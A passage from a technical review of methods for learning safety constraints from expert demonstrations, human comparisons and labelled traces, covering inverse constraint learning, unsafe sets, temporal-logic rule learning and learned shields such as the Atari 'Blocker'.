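| Swimmer | 84% | 42% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway speed | 33% | 14% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway distance | 33% | 19% | 41% | 31% |

No method was best throughout. The adversarial method had the fewest violations on the motorway, but it drove badly, scoring −17.0 on the distance task compared with 4.6 for the variational method. Even the better policies broke the constraint far too often for a real car, even though the expert's demonstrations in these tests respected a single, simple limit.

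Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when some demonstrations break the constraint. As the share of these demonstrations rose from 20% to 80%, violations increased and rewards fell. The maximum-entropy method performed best, although it too deteriorated sharply at 80%. Its network averages over many demonstrations, so a few bad ones don't completely rule out a constraint the way they do in the greedy algorithm.

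### Learning without unsafe data

In the two-level loop, the policy has to try forbidden shortcuts before the program can learn to forbid them. This is harmless in a good simulator but not on a real robot. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this risk by trying the shortcuts only in a learned model. The method uses only safe expert demonstrations and a known reward function.

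First, a neural network learns the dynamics from the demonstrations. The program then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, randomly changes the expert's actions, and predicts the outcome. It adds an estimate of the future reward from the final state, because actions that earn more reward now may lead to less later. If the altered version has a higher total reward than the original, the program treats it as forbidden. This is the same inference as in 2018, but with a learned model in place of known dynamics. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a trajectory must contain a violation if the expert is optimal and both the model and the estimate of future reward are exact.

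The method also gets information from the demonstrations using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of a constrained optimization problem. They imply that if a slight change to an action would have increased the expert's reward, a constraint must have ruled out that change, and the expert must have been at the constraint's boundary.

When an engineer knows the form of the constraint, these conditions can be enough to find the missing number. In one test, a simulated half-cheetah had to keep its position at −3.0 or above, and the program estimated the limit as −2.98 from a single demonstration. For the ant, which had the same limit, it estimated −2.05, which would cause false alarms between −3.0 and −2.05. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from possibly unsafe traces, estimated the ant's limit as −3.99, which would have let the ant go almost one unit into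 the forbidden region.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the full method on four mazes whose obstacles had unknown shapes. They scored each learned map by dividing the area forbidden in both it and the true map by the area forbidden in either. The average score was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. For this comparison they marked the most suspicious 15% of each learned map as forbidden, so the score mainly reflects how well a method located the forbidden areas, not how well it estimated their total size.

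On five simulated robots, policies trained with the new constraints spent 35% to 97% fewer time steps in violation than those trained with ICSDICE. For the ant with a blocked region, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps per thousand, and the average reward rose slightly. The new method learned its constraints from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE used those steps and 200,000 others. The new method's main weakness is its learned dynamics model, which is trained only on expert behaviour. The model is therefore least reliable away from the demonstrations, where the program uses it to predict the shortcuts.

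### When people compare runs instead

People can compare runs even when no expert can give a demonstration. The usual preference model underestimates rare disasters. To correct this, Li and colleagues add a "dead zone" above the safety limit, and training pushes the estimated cost of every run labelled unsafe towards the far edge of that zone and beyond. For example, if the estimate is 0.5 above the limit, the push is about 1.6 times as strong with a dead zone of width 1 than without one.

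The program first learns from a stored set of comparisons and safety labels. While the policy trains, people label small batches of its new runs. The program widens the dead zone if it predicts fewer violations than people report, and narrows it if it predicts more. Another term in the training rule encourages the estimated costs to vary between runs, because a policy can't learn much from nearly identical costs.

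In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 20, the policy ended with an average cost of 18.5. The usual preference model ended with 27.0 and only slightly more reward. In a harder task with a limit of 40, the costs were 37.5 and 50.8, respectively. Training the usual model against a stricter limit reduced its cost but gave a worse balance between cost and reward. The stricter limit would also be hard to choose in practice, because the true costs are unknown.

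The later labels were necessary, since without them the cost in the first task was 22.7, above the limit. Li and colleagues assumed that annotators never make mistakes or contradict themselves, so results with real annotators would probably be worse.

### Staying close to the demonstrations

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) present SafeQIL, a method that judges individual actions by their Q-values without trying to recover a constraint. A Q-value is the total future reward an agent can expect after taking a certain action in a certain state. They object to multiplying the scores of a trajectory's steps, as the neural method does, because after one very low score the product stays near zero whatever happens next, so the agent has little reason to return to safety.

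A network estimates how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations. In familiar states, the agent learns from the ordinary reward. In unfamiliar states, it receives a penalty, and the method also limits the Q-value to that of a similar demonstrated state. If a shortcut through unfamiliar states has an estimated Q-value of 15 but the nearest demonstrated state has a Q-value of only 10, training lowers the shortcut's Q-value towards 10. An agent in an unfamiliar state can still raise its expected reward by moving back to familiar ones.

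Papadopoulos and Vouros controlled simulated robots by keyboard to record 40 safe demonstrations for each of four tasks. They compared SafeQIL with ordinary reinforcement learning and with the variational method from the 2022 benchmark. Each table cell gives the average reward, then the average safety cost.

| Task | No constraint | Variational | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
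| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost in every task, by between 30% and 93%. But its reward was negative in the button and pushing tasks, so part of the reduction there may have come from not completing them. Human demonstrators completed both tasks at no safety cost, so they can be done safely. The variational method did best in the circling task, where the constraint is a simple boundary. In the goal task, its cost was higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, partly because its underlying learning algorithm had a cost of 57 without any constraint.

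SafeQIL still learns by trial and error, so it needs a simulator or a robot that can survive some violations. It produces only a policy and a measure of how familiar a state is, so engineers have no explicit constraint to correct. It also treats a harmless state that no demonstrator visited the same as a dangerous one.

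## What does a constraint learned from demonstrations represent, and does it transfer?

Methods that recover an explicit constraint also confuse states the expert avoided with states the expert never needed to visit. If two constraints differ only in states that neither the expert nor any higher-reward route would visit, more demonstrations of the same task can't show which is correct. In such cases, most training procedures produce a constraint that forbids too much.

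This happens because reinforcement learning usually gives the policy a bonus for randomness to keep it exploring, so the policy has some chance of visiting every state it can reach. The program searches for a constraint that penalizes this policy but not the expert, and the most effective one forbids every state the expert didn't visit. One test in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* used 20 demonstrations on a 6×6 grid, half from an expert who preferred grass and half from one who preferred rocks. The program correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary tiles that neither expert had crossed.

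If a robot wrongly infers a wall from the demonstrations, the error does little harm while the robot repeats the expert's task, since the expert's route stays open. It becomes a problem when the robot has a new goal on the other side of the wall.

### One constraint for many tasks

A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or cleaning dishes. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this overlap between tasks. Each task has its own known reward, but all share the same dynamics and unknown constraint. Experts who carry out many tasks visit more of the kitchen, which leaves fewer harmless states for the learning algorithm to forbid by mistake.

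Their method treats the two nested loops of the neural version as a game between a policy player and a constraint player. Write J(π, c) for the total cost that a policy π can expect under a constraint c. In the single-task game, the policy player looks for the policy that earns the most reward while costing no more than the expert under the current constraint. The constraint player then chooses the c with the largest value of

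J(π, c) − J(expert, c),

averaged over all the policies so far. In the multi-task game there is one policy player for each task, but still only one constraint player, which pools the data from all the tasks. It may choose only constraints that none of the experts violates.

Kim and colleagues prove that at least one constraint from the single-task game leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and is almost as safe. The gap in safety shrinks as the game goes on. The result requires the true constraint to be among the candidates and the expert to be safe, though not necessarily optimal. The guarantee covers only the policy, so the constraint can still be wrong in places the policy does not go.

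Identifying the constraint itself takes far more data. Kim and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. On a grid with 25 cells and four actions, that makes 100 numbers, so each policy is a point in a 100-dimensional space. A constraint divides this space with a flat boundary that has the safe policies on one side. Two points determine a line in a plane, and three determine a plane in ordinary space. Determining this boundary takes 100 independent points, which means 100 optimal experts with different tasks, none of whose behaviour is a mixture of the others'. The constraint must also have reduced every expert's reward, because an expert who would have acted the same way without it provides no evidence about where the boundary lies.

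Few datasets will meet this condition, and Kim and colleagues argue that it is stricter than necessary, because a robot only needs the right constraint in places it might go when pursuing some reward. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the number of demonstrated tasks needed for good average results on new ones grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many tasks. Even with good average results, the robot can still do something unsafe on a rare task.

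In separate tests on a simulated ant, the single-task method recovered a speed limit of 0.75 and a diagonal boundary. The constraint's form, a linear function of speed or position, was given in advance. When random noise was added to the expert's actions, the method no longer recovered the exact limits, but its policies were as safe as the expert and got more reward.

The experiment on the multi-task method used a maze with ten goals. The learner trained in a version without walls and had to infer them from the experts' routes. From demonstrations for a single goal, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then taking their average or maximum also gave a poor map of the walls. Pooling all ten sets of demonstrations before learning recovered the walls approximately.

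### The failure set or the unsafe set?

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) showed that, under ideal conditions, a program with plenty of demonstrations from many tasks recovers the larger unsafe set rather than the failure set. The failure set would be, for example, the location of the walls or the states in which the car touches the obstacle.

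They first prove a lemma about two experts with the same goal and dynamics, one of whom must stay out of the failure set and the other out of the unsafe set. Both experts have exactly the same best policies. A policy that never fails can't enter the unsafe set, because failure would then be inevitable, and a policy that never enters the unsafe set can't fail, because the failure set lies inside it. The two rules therefore permit the same policies. With the car from earlier, "never touch the obstacle" and "never let the gap fall below speed squared over ten" produce identical driving. The same reasoning applies to any set that contains the failure set and lies within the unsafe set, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish between these sets.

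The lemma leaves open which of these sets the program will return. The theorem settles this for one round of the game, starting with no constraint. The constraint player trains a classifier to separate the states the learner visits from those the expert visits. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

c(s) = log(learner's share of time in s / expert's share of time in s).

If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert spends 1%, the state's score is log 2, or about 0.7. If the expert never visits the state, the score is infinite and the state is forbidden. The learner visits every state, while the expert visits every safe state and no unsafe ones, so the states with infinite scores are exactly the unsafe ones.

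The theorem requires exact optimization, a perfect classifier, and an expert who favours high rewards but acts with enough randomness to visit every safe state. Without this last assumption, safe states that the expert skipped would also get infinite scores, and the constraint would again be too strict. The assumption is odd because it describes someone who drives somewhat at random yet never passes the point of no return. Pooling many tasks makes the assumption easier to satisfy, since the experts only have to cover the safe states collectively.

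Qadri and colleagues tested how much of this holds in practice, using the method of Kim and colleagues. A simulated car-like robot, whose state was its position and heading, had to drive around a circular obstacle in wind. They collected demonstrations for about 200 start-goal pairs. They tested an agile version of the robot and a less agile one, and computed the true unsafe set of each from the known obstacle and dynamics.

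Both robots move forward at a speed of 0.6 unless the controls change it, and the wind can add up to 0.6 in each of two directions. The agile robot can change its speed by 1.5, so it can reverse at 0.9 and back away from an obstacle straight ahead in any wind. The other robot can change its speed by only 0.7, so it can reverse at only 0.1 and the wind can push it into the obstacle. The agile robot's true unsafe set was therefore little more than the obstacle, while the less agile robot's was clearly larger. The learned constraints resembled the true unsafe sets in both cases, with errors that Qadri and colleagues attribute to thin coverage. They think earlier researchers took learned constraints for failure sets because those researchers mostly tested agile systems, where the failure set and the unsafe set hardly differ.

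This is useful for a shield on the same robot, because a shield needs the unsafe set, and here that set is learned from safe demonstrations without anyone having to define failure. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses constraint learning this way to train a function that marks safe states and that a shield can use to correct a robot's actions.

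### New brakes

A change in the dynamics changes the car's unsafe set, as on the wet road. Better brakes that slow the car at 8 m/s² shorten its stopping distance from 40 m to 25 m, so a constraint learned with the old brakes causes false alarms at gaps between 25 and 40 m. In a narrow street, that constraint might leave the car no permitted way to drive.

The reverse transfer is dangerous. If the weaker car's shield checks only whether the current state is in the set learned from the stronger car, it will start braking at 25 m, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

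A planner with an accurate model of the weaker car can use the same constraint safely if it plans far enough ahead. If a plan reaches a 30 m gap at 20 m/s, the car enters the forbidden region about 13 m later even under full braking, so the planner rejects the plan. Repeating this check for other gaps shows that the car must start braking by 40 m, the correct distance for this car. Qadri and colleagues make the general point for a robot agile enough that its unsafe set is the failure set. A less agile robot can use a constraint learned from that robot without losing performance, as long as it optimizes its policy under its own dynamics. If the first robot is only moderately agile, the second may avoid more than necessary, because it treats the first robot's unsafe set as a solid obstacle. In the braking example, the weaker car does not avoid more than necessary.

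The unsafe set is comparable to a value function, which gives the future reward an agent can expect from each state. A value function makes it easier to find a good policy than a reward function does, but it is harder to reuse when the dynamics change.

For future work, they propose collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. This would have limited benefit for the car. The unsafe set for 8 m/s² lies within the one for 5 m/s², so the combined constraint would be the same as the one for 8 m/s². At 20 m/s it would still forbid gaps of up to 25 m, and it would approach the failure set only if someone demonstrated with ever stronger brakes. If any one of the learned constraints wrongly allowed a state, the combined constraint would allow it too.

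Demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics similarly make it possible to transfer rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Its method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations under whichever dynamics would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. The guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics, but only for rewards, and constraints may not behave the same way.

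Qadri and colleagues also suggest limiting what the constraint can depend on. Suppose the car's constraint can depend on the gap but not the speed. Careful drivers creep up to obstacles when parking, so the demonstrations include every gap except zero. The learned constraint is then the failure set, which applies to any car. It no longer indicates when to brake, so a planner or shield has to work that out from the dynamics. In the maze test of Kim and colleagues, the constraint likewise depended only on the ant's position, which may partly explain why it looked like a map of the walls.

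### Is a constraint better than a penalty?

A program could also skip the constraint and infer a reward function that makes unsafe states unattractive. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for a broad class of constraints the two problems are the same. Constrained reinforcement learning usually works by subtracting a penalty from the reward r, so that the policy maximizes

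r − λc,

where c is the cost and λ is a weight that training raises for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. When the cost is fixed, this weight is necessary. But when the program is learning the cost anyway, and may multiply it by any positive number, it can absorb λ into c. This removes one of the three nested optimizations, and what remains is ordinary reward inference with part of the reward already known. Unbounded costs do invalidate the proof that Kim and colleagues gave for their game, although large neural networks rarely meet its conditions in the first place.

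Hugessen and colleagues compared the simpler method with the maximum-entropy method on the five simulated robots from the 2022 benchmark. With a few modifications, the simpler method earned more reward before the first violation and generally had fewer violations. The most useful modification pulled the learned cost of the expert's own steps towards zero. But results varied a lot from run to run, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms. When they tried to rebuild the maximum-entropy method with their own algorithm, it performed worse than the published version, so the tests don't isolate the effect of dropping λ.

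Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that learning a penalty takes fewer samples than learning a constraint. Their bounds differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For γ = 0.9, this is a factor of 100. But they caution that a penalty that is just large enough in one environment may be too small in another.

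Their example has two routes, one of which passes through an unsafe state. The expert takes the safe route although it earns less. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe state explains this choice. Then the rewards change slightly:

| Route | Old reward | Old reward after penalty | New reward | New reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the unsafe state | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Around it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

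With the new rewards, an agent that relies on the penalty takes the unsafe route. A hard constraint would exclude that route at any reward. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in four grid worlds, where they raised the goal reward from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. The penalties were quicker to learn but led to unsafe policies after the change, while the policies trained with learned constraints ended up safe.

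Hugessen and colleagues had already suggested fixing this by learning the cost as a penalty but reusing it as a constraint, with a new λ for each new task. In the two-route example, training would raise λ until the unsafe route was no longer attractive. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to use the learned cost. Reuse works best if that cost is exactly zero in every safe state. A neural network will probably assign small positive costs to some safe states, so an engineer then has to decide how much total cost to allow.

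The guarantee from Yue and colleagues covers only actions that are forbidden in both environments and would have earned more reward than the expert's choice in both. It also requires a hard constraint. If the specification allows some total cost, the learned cost behaves more like a penalty, and a change in the dynamics can offset it.

Ignoring a constraint can also distort the inferred reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where the constraint is known and the reward is not. In one example, an agent chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and a safety rule limits the second action to 75% of choices. The expert, who acts with some randomness, chooses it 75% of the time. A method that ignores the rule infers a reward difference of only 1.1, which would produce the same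 behaviour without the rule. Without the limit, the expert would choose the second action 88% of the time, but an agent with the inferred reward would still choose it 75% of the time.

Even a program that is given the rule can't determine the true difference, because any value of 1.1 or more leads to the same choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for experts with this kind of randomness, a reward transfers to all nearby dynamics and all constraint limits only if the program recovers it exactly, apart from an added constant. If the reward can be any function of state and action, demonstrations under a single set of dynamics are never enough to recover it this precisely when there is more than one state. Restricting the reward to a small set of suitable features can make exact recovery possible, and an engineer who knows the dynamics can check in advance whether the features are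 suitable.

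## How can temporal rules be learned from example traces?

The constraints inferred so far mark single states or actions as forbidden. A rule such as "check the pressure before opening the valve" also depends on what happened earlier, and the robot's current position and speed don't show whether it has made the check. Temporal logic can express such rules. Given traces labelled safe or unsafe, a program usually searches for the smallest formula that holds on every safe trace and fails on every unsafe one.

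Suppose a maintenance robot does one thing at each step: it checks the pressure, opens the valve or waits. (The steps could equally be tool calls in a software agent's log.) A person has labelled five runs, and at least two rules fit all the labels:

| Trace | Label | "The first step is check" | "No open until check" |
|---|---|---|---|
| check, open | safe | holds | holds |
| check, wait, open | safe | holds | holds |
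| open | unsafe | fails | fails |
| open, check | unsafe | fails | fails |
| wait, open | unsafe | fails | fails |
| wait, check, open | none yet | fails | holds |

The two rules disagree on the last run, so asking the person one question is enough to choose between them. Without that question, a program that looks for the smallest formula picks the first rule, which is probably not what the person meant.

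### Searching by size

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) uses a SAT solver for the search. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The paper defines a formula's size as the number of its distinct parts. "No open until check" has size 4, because its parts are "open", "not open", "check" and the whole formula. A predicate on its own, such as "check", has size 1. Since a formula applies from the first step of a trace, this one means that the first step is a check.

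For a given size n, the program describes an unknown formula as a diagram with n nodes. The solver has to decide three things:

1. which predicate or operator each node contains
2. which other nodes each operator applies to
3. at which steps of each trace each node's part of the formula is true.

The conditions restrict how these choices can be combined. For example, a "not" node must be true exactly where the node below it is false. The top node must be true at the first step of every safe trace and false at the first step of every unsafe one. If the solver finds values that meet all the conditions, the program reads the formula off the diagram. If there are none, it tries n + 1. In the valve example, it stops at n = 1 with the formula "check". A shield built from this rule would not let the robot wait before checking.

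Finding a formula that separates safe traces from unsafe ones is easy if the formula can be any size, but the result is nearly useless. A program can describe the first difference between each safe trace and each unsafe trace, then join the descriptions with "and" and "or". With 100 traces of each kind, the formula would have 10,000 pieces and would mostly restate the data. Neider and Gavran also want small formulas so that people can read them. Because there are few small formulas, one that fits many traces is less likely to do so by luck, though this doesn't help much with only five traces.

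### Why the search is slow

Finding the smallest formula is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed formula quickly, but no algorithm can always find the smallest one in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proved NP-hardness for full linear temporal logic by translating the SAT problem into a formula-learning problem. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) showed that the problem is NP-complete for linear temporal logic and two related logics if formulas can contain any number of operators that join two parts, such as "and" or "until".

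Using a simpler language doesn't necessarily make formulas easier to learn. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) studies formulas without "until" or "not". The learning problem is NP-complete if formulas can use both "eventually" and "and", even when only three different things can happen at a step. Formulas built only from "always" and "and" are among the easy cases. For three kinds of step, the paper's upper bound on the number of formulas of size k or less is 32^k, about 33,000 for size 3 and 34 billion for size 7.

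Practical tools try to avoid most of this work. Bolt, which Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) describe in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, builds formulas from smaller ones and stores each as a string of bits showing where it is true in the traces. If two formulas have identical bits, the program keeps only one. At around size 8, there are too many formulas to continue this way, so Bolt combines those it already has using only "and" and "or". It can miss the smallest formula because it stops adding temporal operators beyond that size. On more than 70% of the benchmarks, Bolt was over 100 times faster than earlier tools, and in 98% of cases its formula was no larger than theirs.

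Discarding duplicates is harmless if any formula that fits the traces is acceptable. In the valve example, however, "check" and "no open until check" have the same bits at every step of all five traces, so a program that keeps only the smaller formula discards the rule the person probably meant. It would have to build that rule again if a sixth trace distinguished the two.

### Asking about the traces where rules disagree

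Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, keep the alternatives and ask a person to choose between them indirectly. The person never has to read a formula, only to label traces. Their program works as follows:

1. List every formula up to a given size that fits the labels so far, and take a smallest one as the current hypothesis.
2. Pick a rival from the list and look for a trace on which the two disagree.
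3. If no such trace exists, the two are equivalent, so drop the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, ask the person to label the trace, and delete every formula that gives the wrong answer. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival replaces it.
5. Repeat until no rival is left.

The program looks for a disagreement by checking both formulas on all possible traces, shortest first. For the two valve rules, it could ask about "wait, check", which is shorter than the question in the table and more informative. A third rule, "at some point there is a check, and later an open", fits all five labels and would also accept "wait, check, open", but it permits the dangerous run "open, check, open". This rule rejects "wait, check", so if the person calls that run safe, the program can delete both wrong rules at once.

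The program could also ask whether a run containing only "wait" is safe, since the rule "no open until check" rejects it. If the person says it is safe, "or never open at all" must be added to the rule.

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas, with a simulated teacher that always gave the correct label. Twenty targets allowed any sequence of events, and the other sixteen belonged to four simulated environments, including a taxi and a grid world with a locked door. When the program compared all rival formulas, it identified the target in every run. Even with millions of candidate formulas, it needed about ten initial labels plus an average of 6.2 questions for unrestricted traces and 2.5 in the environments.

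A shortcut that compared the hypothesis with only three alternatives per round was less reliable. It succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 unrestricted runs, depending on how the program ordered the alternatives, and in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the environments. The three alternatives were often rewordings of the hypothesis, so the program had no query to make and stopped too early.

Random testing caught few of these errors in the environments. If a formula agrees with all of 60 random traces, we can be 95% confident that it misclassifies at most 5% of such traces. But 60 tests exposed only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas. The wrong formulas that passed even 300 tests misclassified at most 0.2% of random traces, though those rare traces could be the ones that matter for a safety rule.

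A rule can also be identified only up to equivalence in its environment. In the taxi world, "eventually deliver" and "pick up, then eventually deliver" are equivalent because a delivery requires a pickup. No question can distinguish them there, but they would differ in a world that allowed deliveries without pickups. Demonstrations likewise can't distinguish between constraints that lead to the same behaviour.

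The person can also give hints, such as "something required is missing" or "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". When the program used correct hints about the type of problem to narrow the search, it needed 10% fewer labels for unrestricted traces and 16% fewer in the environments. Incorrect hints used this way reduced its success to 74 of 100 and 43 of 80 runs. Using hints only to choose which competing rules to compare first was safer, because even incorrect hints never prevented a full comparison from finding the target rule.

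The program also needs a limit on formula size. In the tests, this was always one more than the size of the target formula, which nobody would know in practice. A generous limit takes more time and memory. Raising it from 8 to 9 increased one run to 31 million formulas, 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory.

### Wrong labels and faulty logs

People make mistakes, and in this method a single wrong label permanently rules out the true formula. Methods for noisy data instead search for a small formula that misclassifies only a low share of the traces. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) does this with a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many conditions as possible when it can't satisfy them all.

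A trace can also be recorded incorrectly even if its label is right. If a sensor misses the check in the first safe run, the log contains a blank step followed by "open", and neither valve rule fits any longer. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) replace each recorded trace with a group of all traces within a certain Hamming distance, which is the number of yes-or-no entries that differ. A formula has to classify only one trace in each group correctly, and it may fail on a limited share of the groups. With a distance of 1, the group for the faulty log includes "check, open", so both rules fit again.

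This tolerance also makes it easier for wrong formulas to fit, and the groups grow quickly as the allowed distance increases. A ten-step log with three predicates has 31 possible versions within distance 1 and almost 32,000 within distance 4.

The results are mixed, and Fahim and colleagues call them preliminary. In one test, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. From three of four sets of corrupted traces, the method learned "the air conditioning is on only when the room is occupied". This reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature, so a controller could obey it by never cooling the room. In another test, the true rule was "never *x*", and the method learned only "not *x* at the first step". An earlier MaxSAT method learned "always *x*" from the same traces. The new method's formulas were often closer to the true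 rules than the earlier method's, but none of these three would be safe to put in a shield without someone reading it first.

### When every trace is safe

Unsafe traces may be too dangerous to collect. With only safe (positive) traces, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which permits everything. A formula that permits only the recorded traces also fits. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) cites Gold's 1967 proof that no method can be sure of eventually identifying rules of this kind from positive examples alone.

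Their remedy is to limit the formula's size and then look for the tightest one, meaning that no other formula within the limit fits the safe traces and permits strictly fewer traces overall. Choosing the tightest formula excludes "true", and the size limit discourages memorization. But this method can't recover the intended valve rule from the two safe runs. Every trace that starts with a check also satisfies "no open until check", so "check" is both smaller and tighter than the intended rule. A higher size limit makes the result even stricter, for example by adding that the robot must eventually open the valve. A safe run that begins with "wait" would rule out "check", so the demonstrations need to include harmless variations as well as the standard procedure.

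Chou and colleagues instead assume that the demonstrator is efficient, and use the routes the expert passed up in place of the missing unsafe traces. Roy and colleagues don't make that assumption, so their method can be used on systems whose goals are unknown, but how strict the rule is then depends on the size limit.

People can also compare traces instead of labelling them. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) uses such comparisons to learn an automaton that ranks traces. Finding the smallest such automaton is again NP-complete.

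### Learning the numbers

Signal temporal logic adds thresholds, which are often the only unknown part of a rule. An engineer may know that a car must always keep a minimum gap but not how large it should be. The engineer then writes a template, "the gap is always at least c", and a program searches for the value of c.

Suppose the smallest gaps in two safe runs were 3.0 and 2.2 m, and in two unsafe runs 1.4 and 0.5 m. A run's robustness is its smallest gap minus the threshold c, which should be positive for safe runs and negative for unsafe ones. Any c between 1.4 and 2.2 m works. A value near 2.2 risks flagging safe runs, and one near 1.4 risks missing unsafe ones. To narrow the range, someone has to label a run whose smallest gap lies inside it.

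Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, generate such runs by learning the thresholds and a policy together. The program starts with a template and ten traces of each kind. It chooses the thresholds that minimize

½ (share of safe traces rejected + share of unsafe traces accepted),

using Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the error to decide which values to try next. It then trains a policy under the resulting rule, and a person labels 50 of the policy's runs. These labels go into the next estimate, and the cycle ends when enough of the runs are safe. Because the policy is trying to maximize its reward, it will often push against the current limit, so many of its runs should fall where labels are most useful.

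The table compares average violations per episode for policies trained with no rule, the learned rule, or the true rule.

| Task | Unknown numbers | Labels after the first 20 | No rule | Learned rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle between two boundaries | 2 | about 450 | 390.3 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Reach goals among eight hazards | 16 | about 850 | 48.8 | 24.3 | 4.9 |
| Run below a speed limit | 1 | about 300 | 957.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

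In the circling task, the true boundaries were at −1.20 and 1.0, and the program put them at −0.93 and 1.064. The first error causes false alarms and the second causes misses. The formula above weights both kinds of error equally, although a miss is usually worse for a safety rule.

The learned speed limit was 3.35 and the true limit was 3.21, but the learned limit classified every test trace correctly, evidently because no trace had a top speed between the two. One hazard's learned centre was 0.6 units from its true centre. Each hazard's radius was only 0.4, so an agent could drive through the middle of that hazard without breaking the learned rule. The rule still misclassified only about 5% of the traces.

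Yifru and Baheri generated the labels automatically from the true rule, so their experiment doesn't show how well the method would handle human labeling errors. They also note that the method doesn't guarantee a safe policy. Later papers address rule learning and policy safety separately. *ILCL* (2025) infers logical constraints from demonstrations that obey them. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) enforces signal temporal logic rules throughout training as well as in the finished policy.

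### Only the predicates in the log

All these methods can use only the predicates they are given. Yifru and Baheri's template specified eight circular hazards and their sizes, so the program only had to find their positions. If one hazard had been a slippery patch that no predicate described, no choice of coordinates would have expressed it properly.

The same thing can happen with the valve if the log records "open" and "wait" but not "check". The safe runs become "blank, open" and "blank, wait, open", and the rule "the first step is neither open nor wait" fits all five labels. A shield enforcing this rule would let the robot open the valve after any unrecorded first step, such as turning on a light. The engineer can't detect this problem from the data. If a safe run and an unsafe run had looked identical in the log, no formula could have separated them, and the engineer would have had a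 sign that a predicate was missing.

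## How can a shield be learned from labelled failures?

People who can't list the predicates a rule needs can often recognise a failure. Several methods use this ability to learn a shield directly from images. An early method copied a person's decisions about which actions to block. In later methods, people label only the frames where a failure is visible, and an algorithm computes which earlier states lead to failure.

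### Copying a person who blocks actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether an agent could learn to play Atari games without a single catastrophe. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so they defined one for each game. In *Pong*, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen; in *Space Invaders*, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers; and in *Road Runner*, losing a life on Level 1.

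For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The program recorded each situation, the agent's proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. An image classifier called the Blocker then learned to predict the person's decisions and took over for 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed. The researchers chose its threshold to avoid misses, even if that meant more false alarms.

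Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while those with oversight caused none in *Pong* and *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. The *Pong* Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when attached to other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

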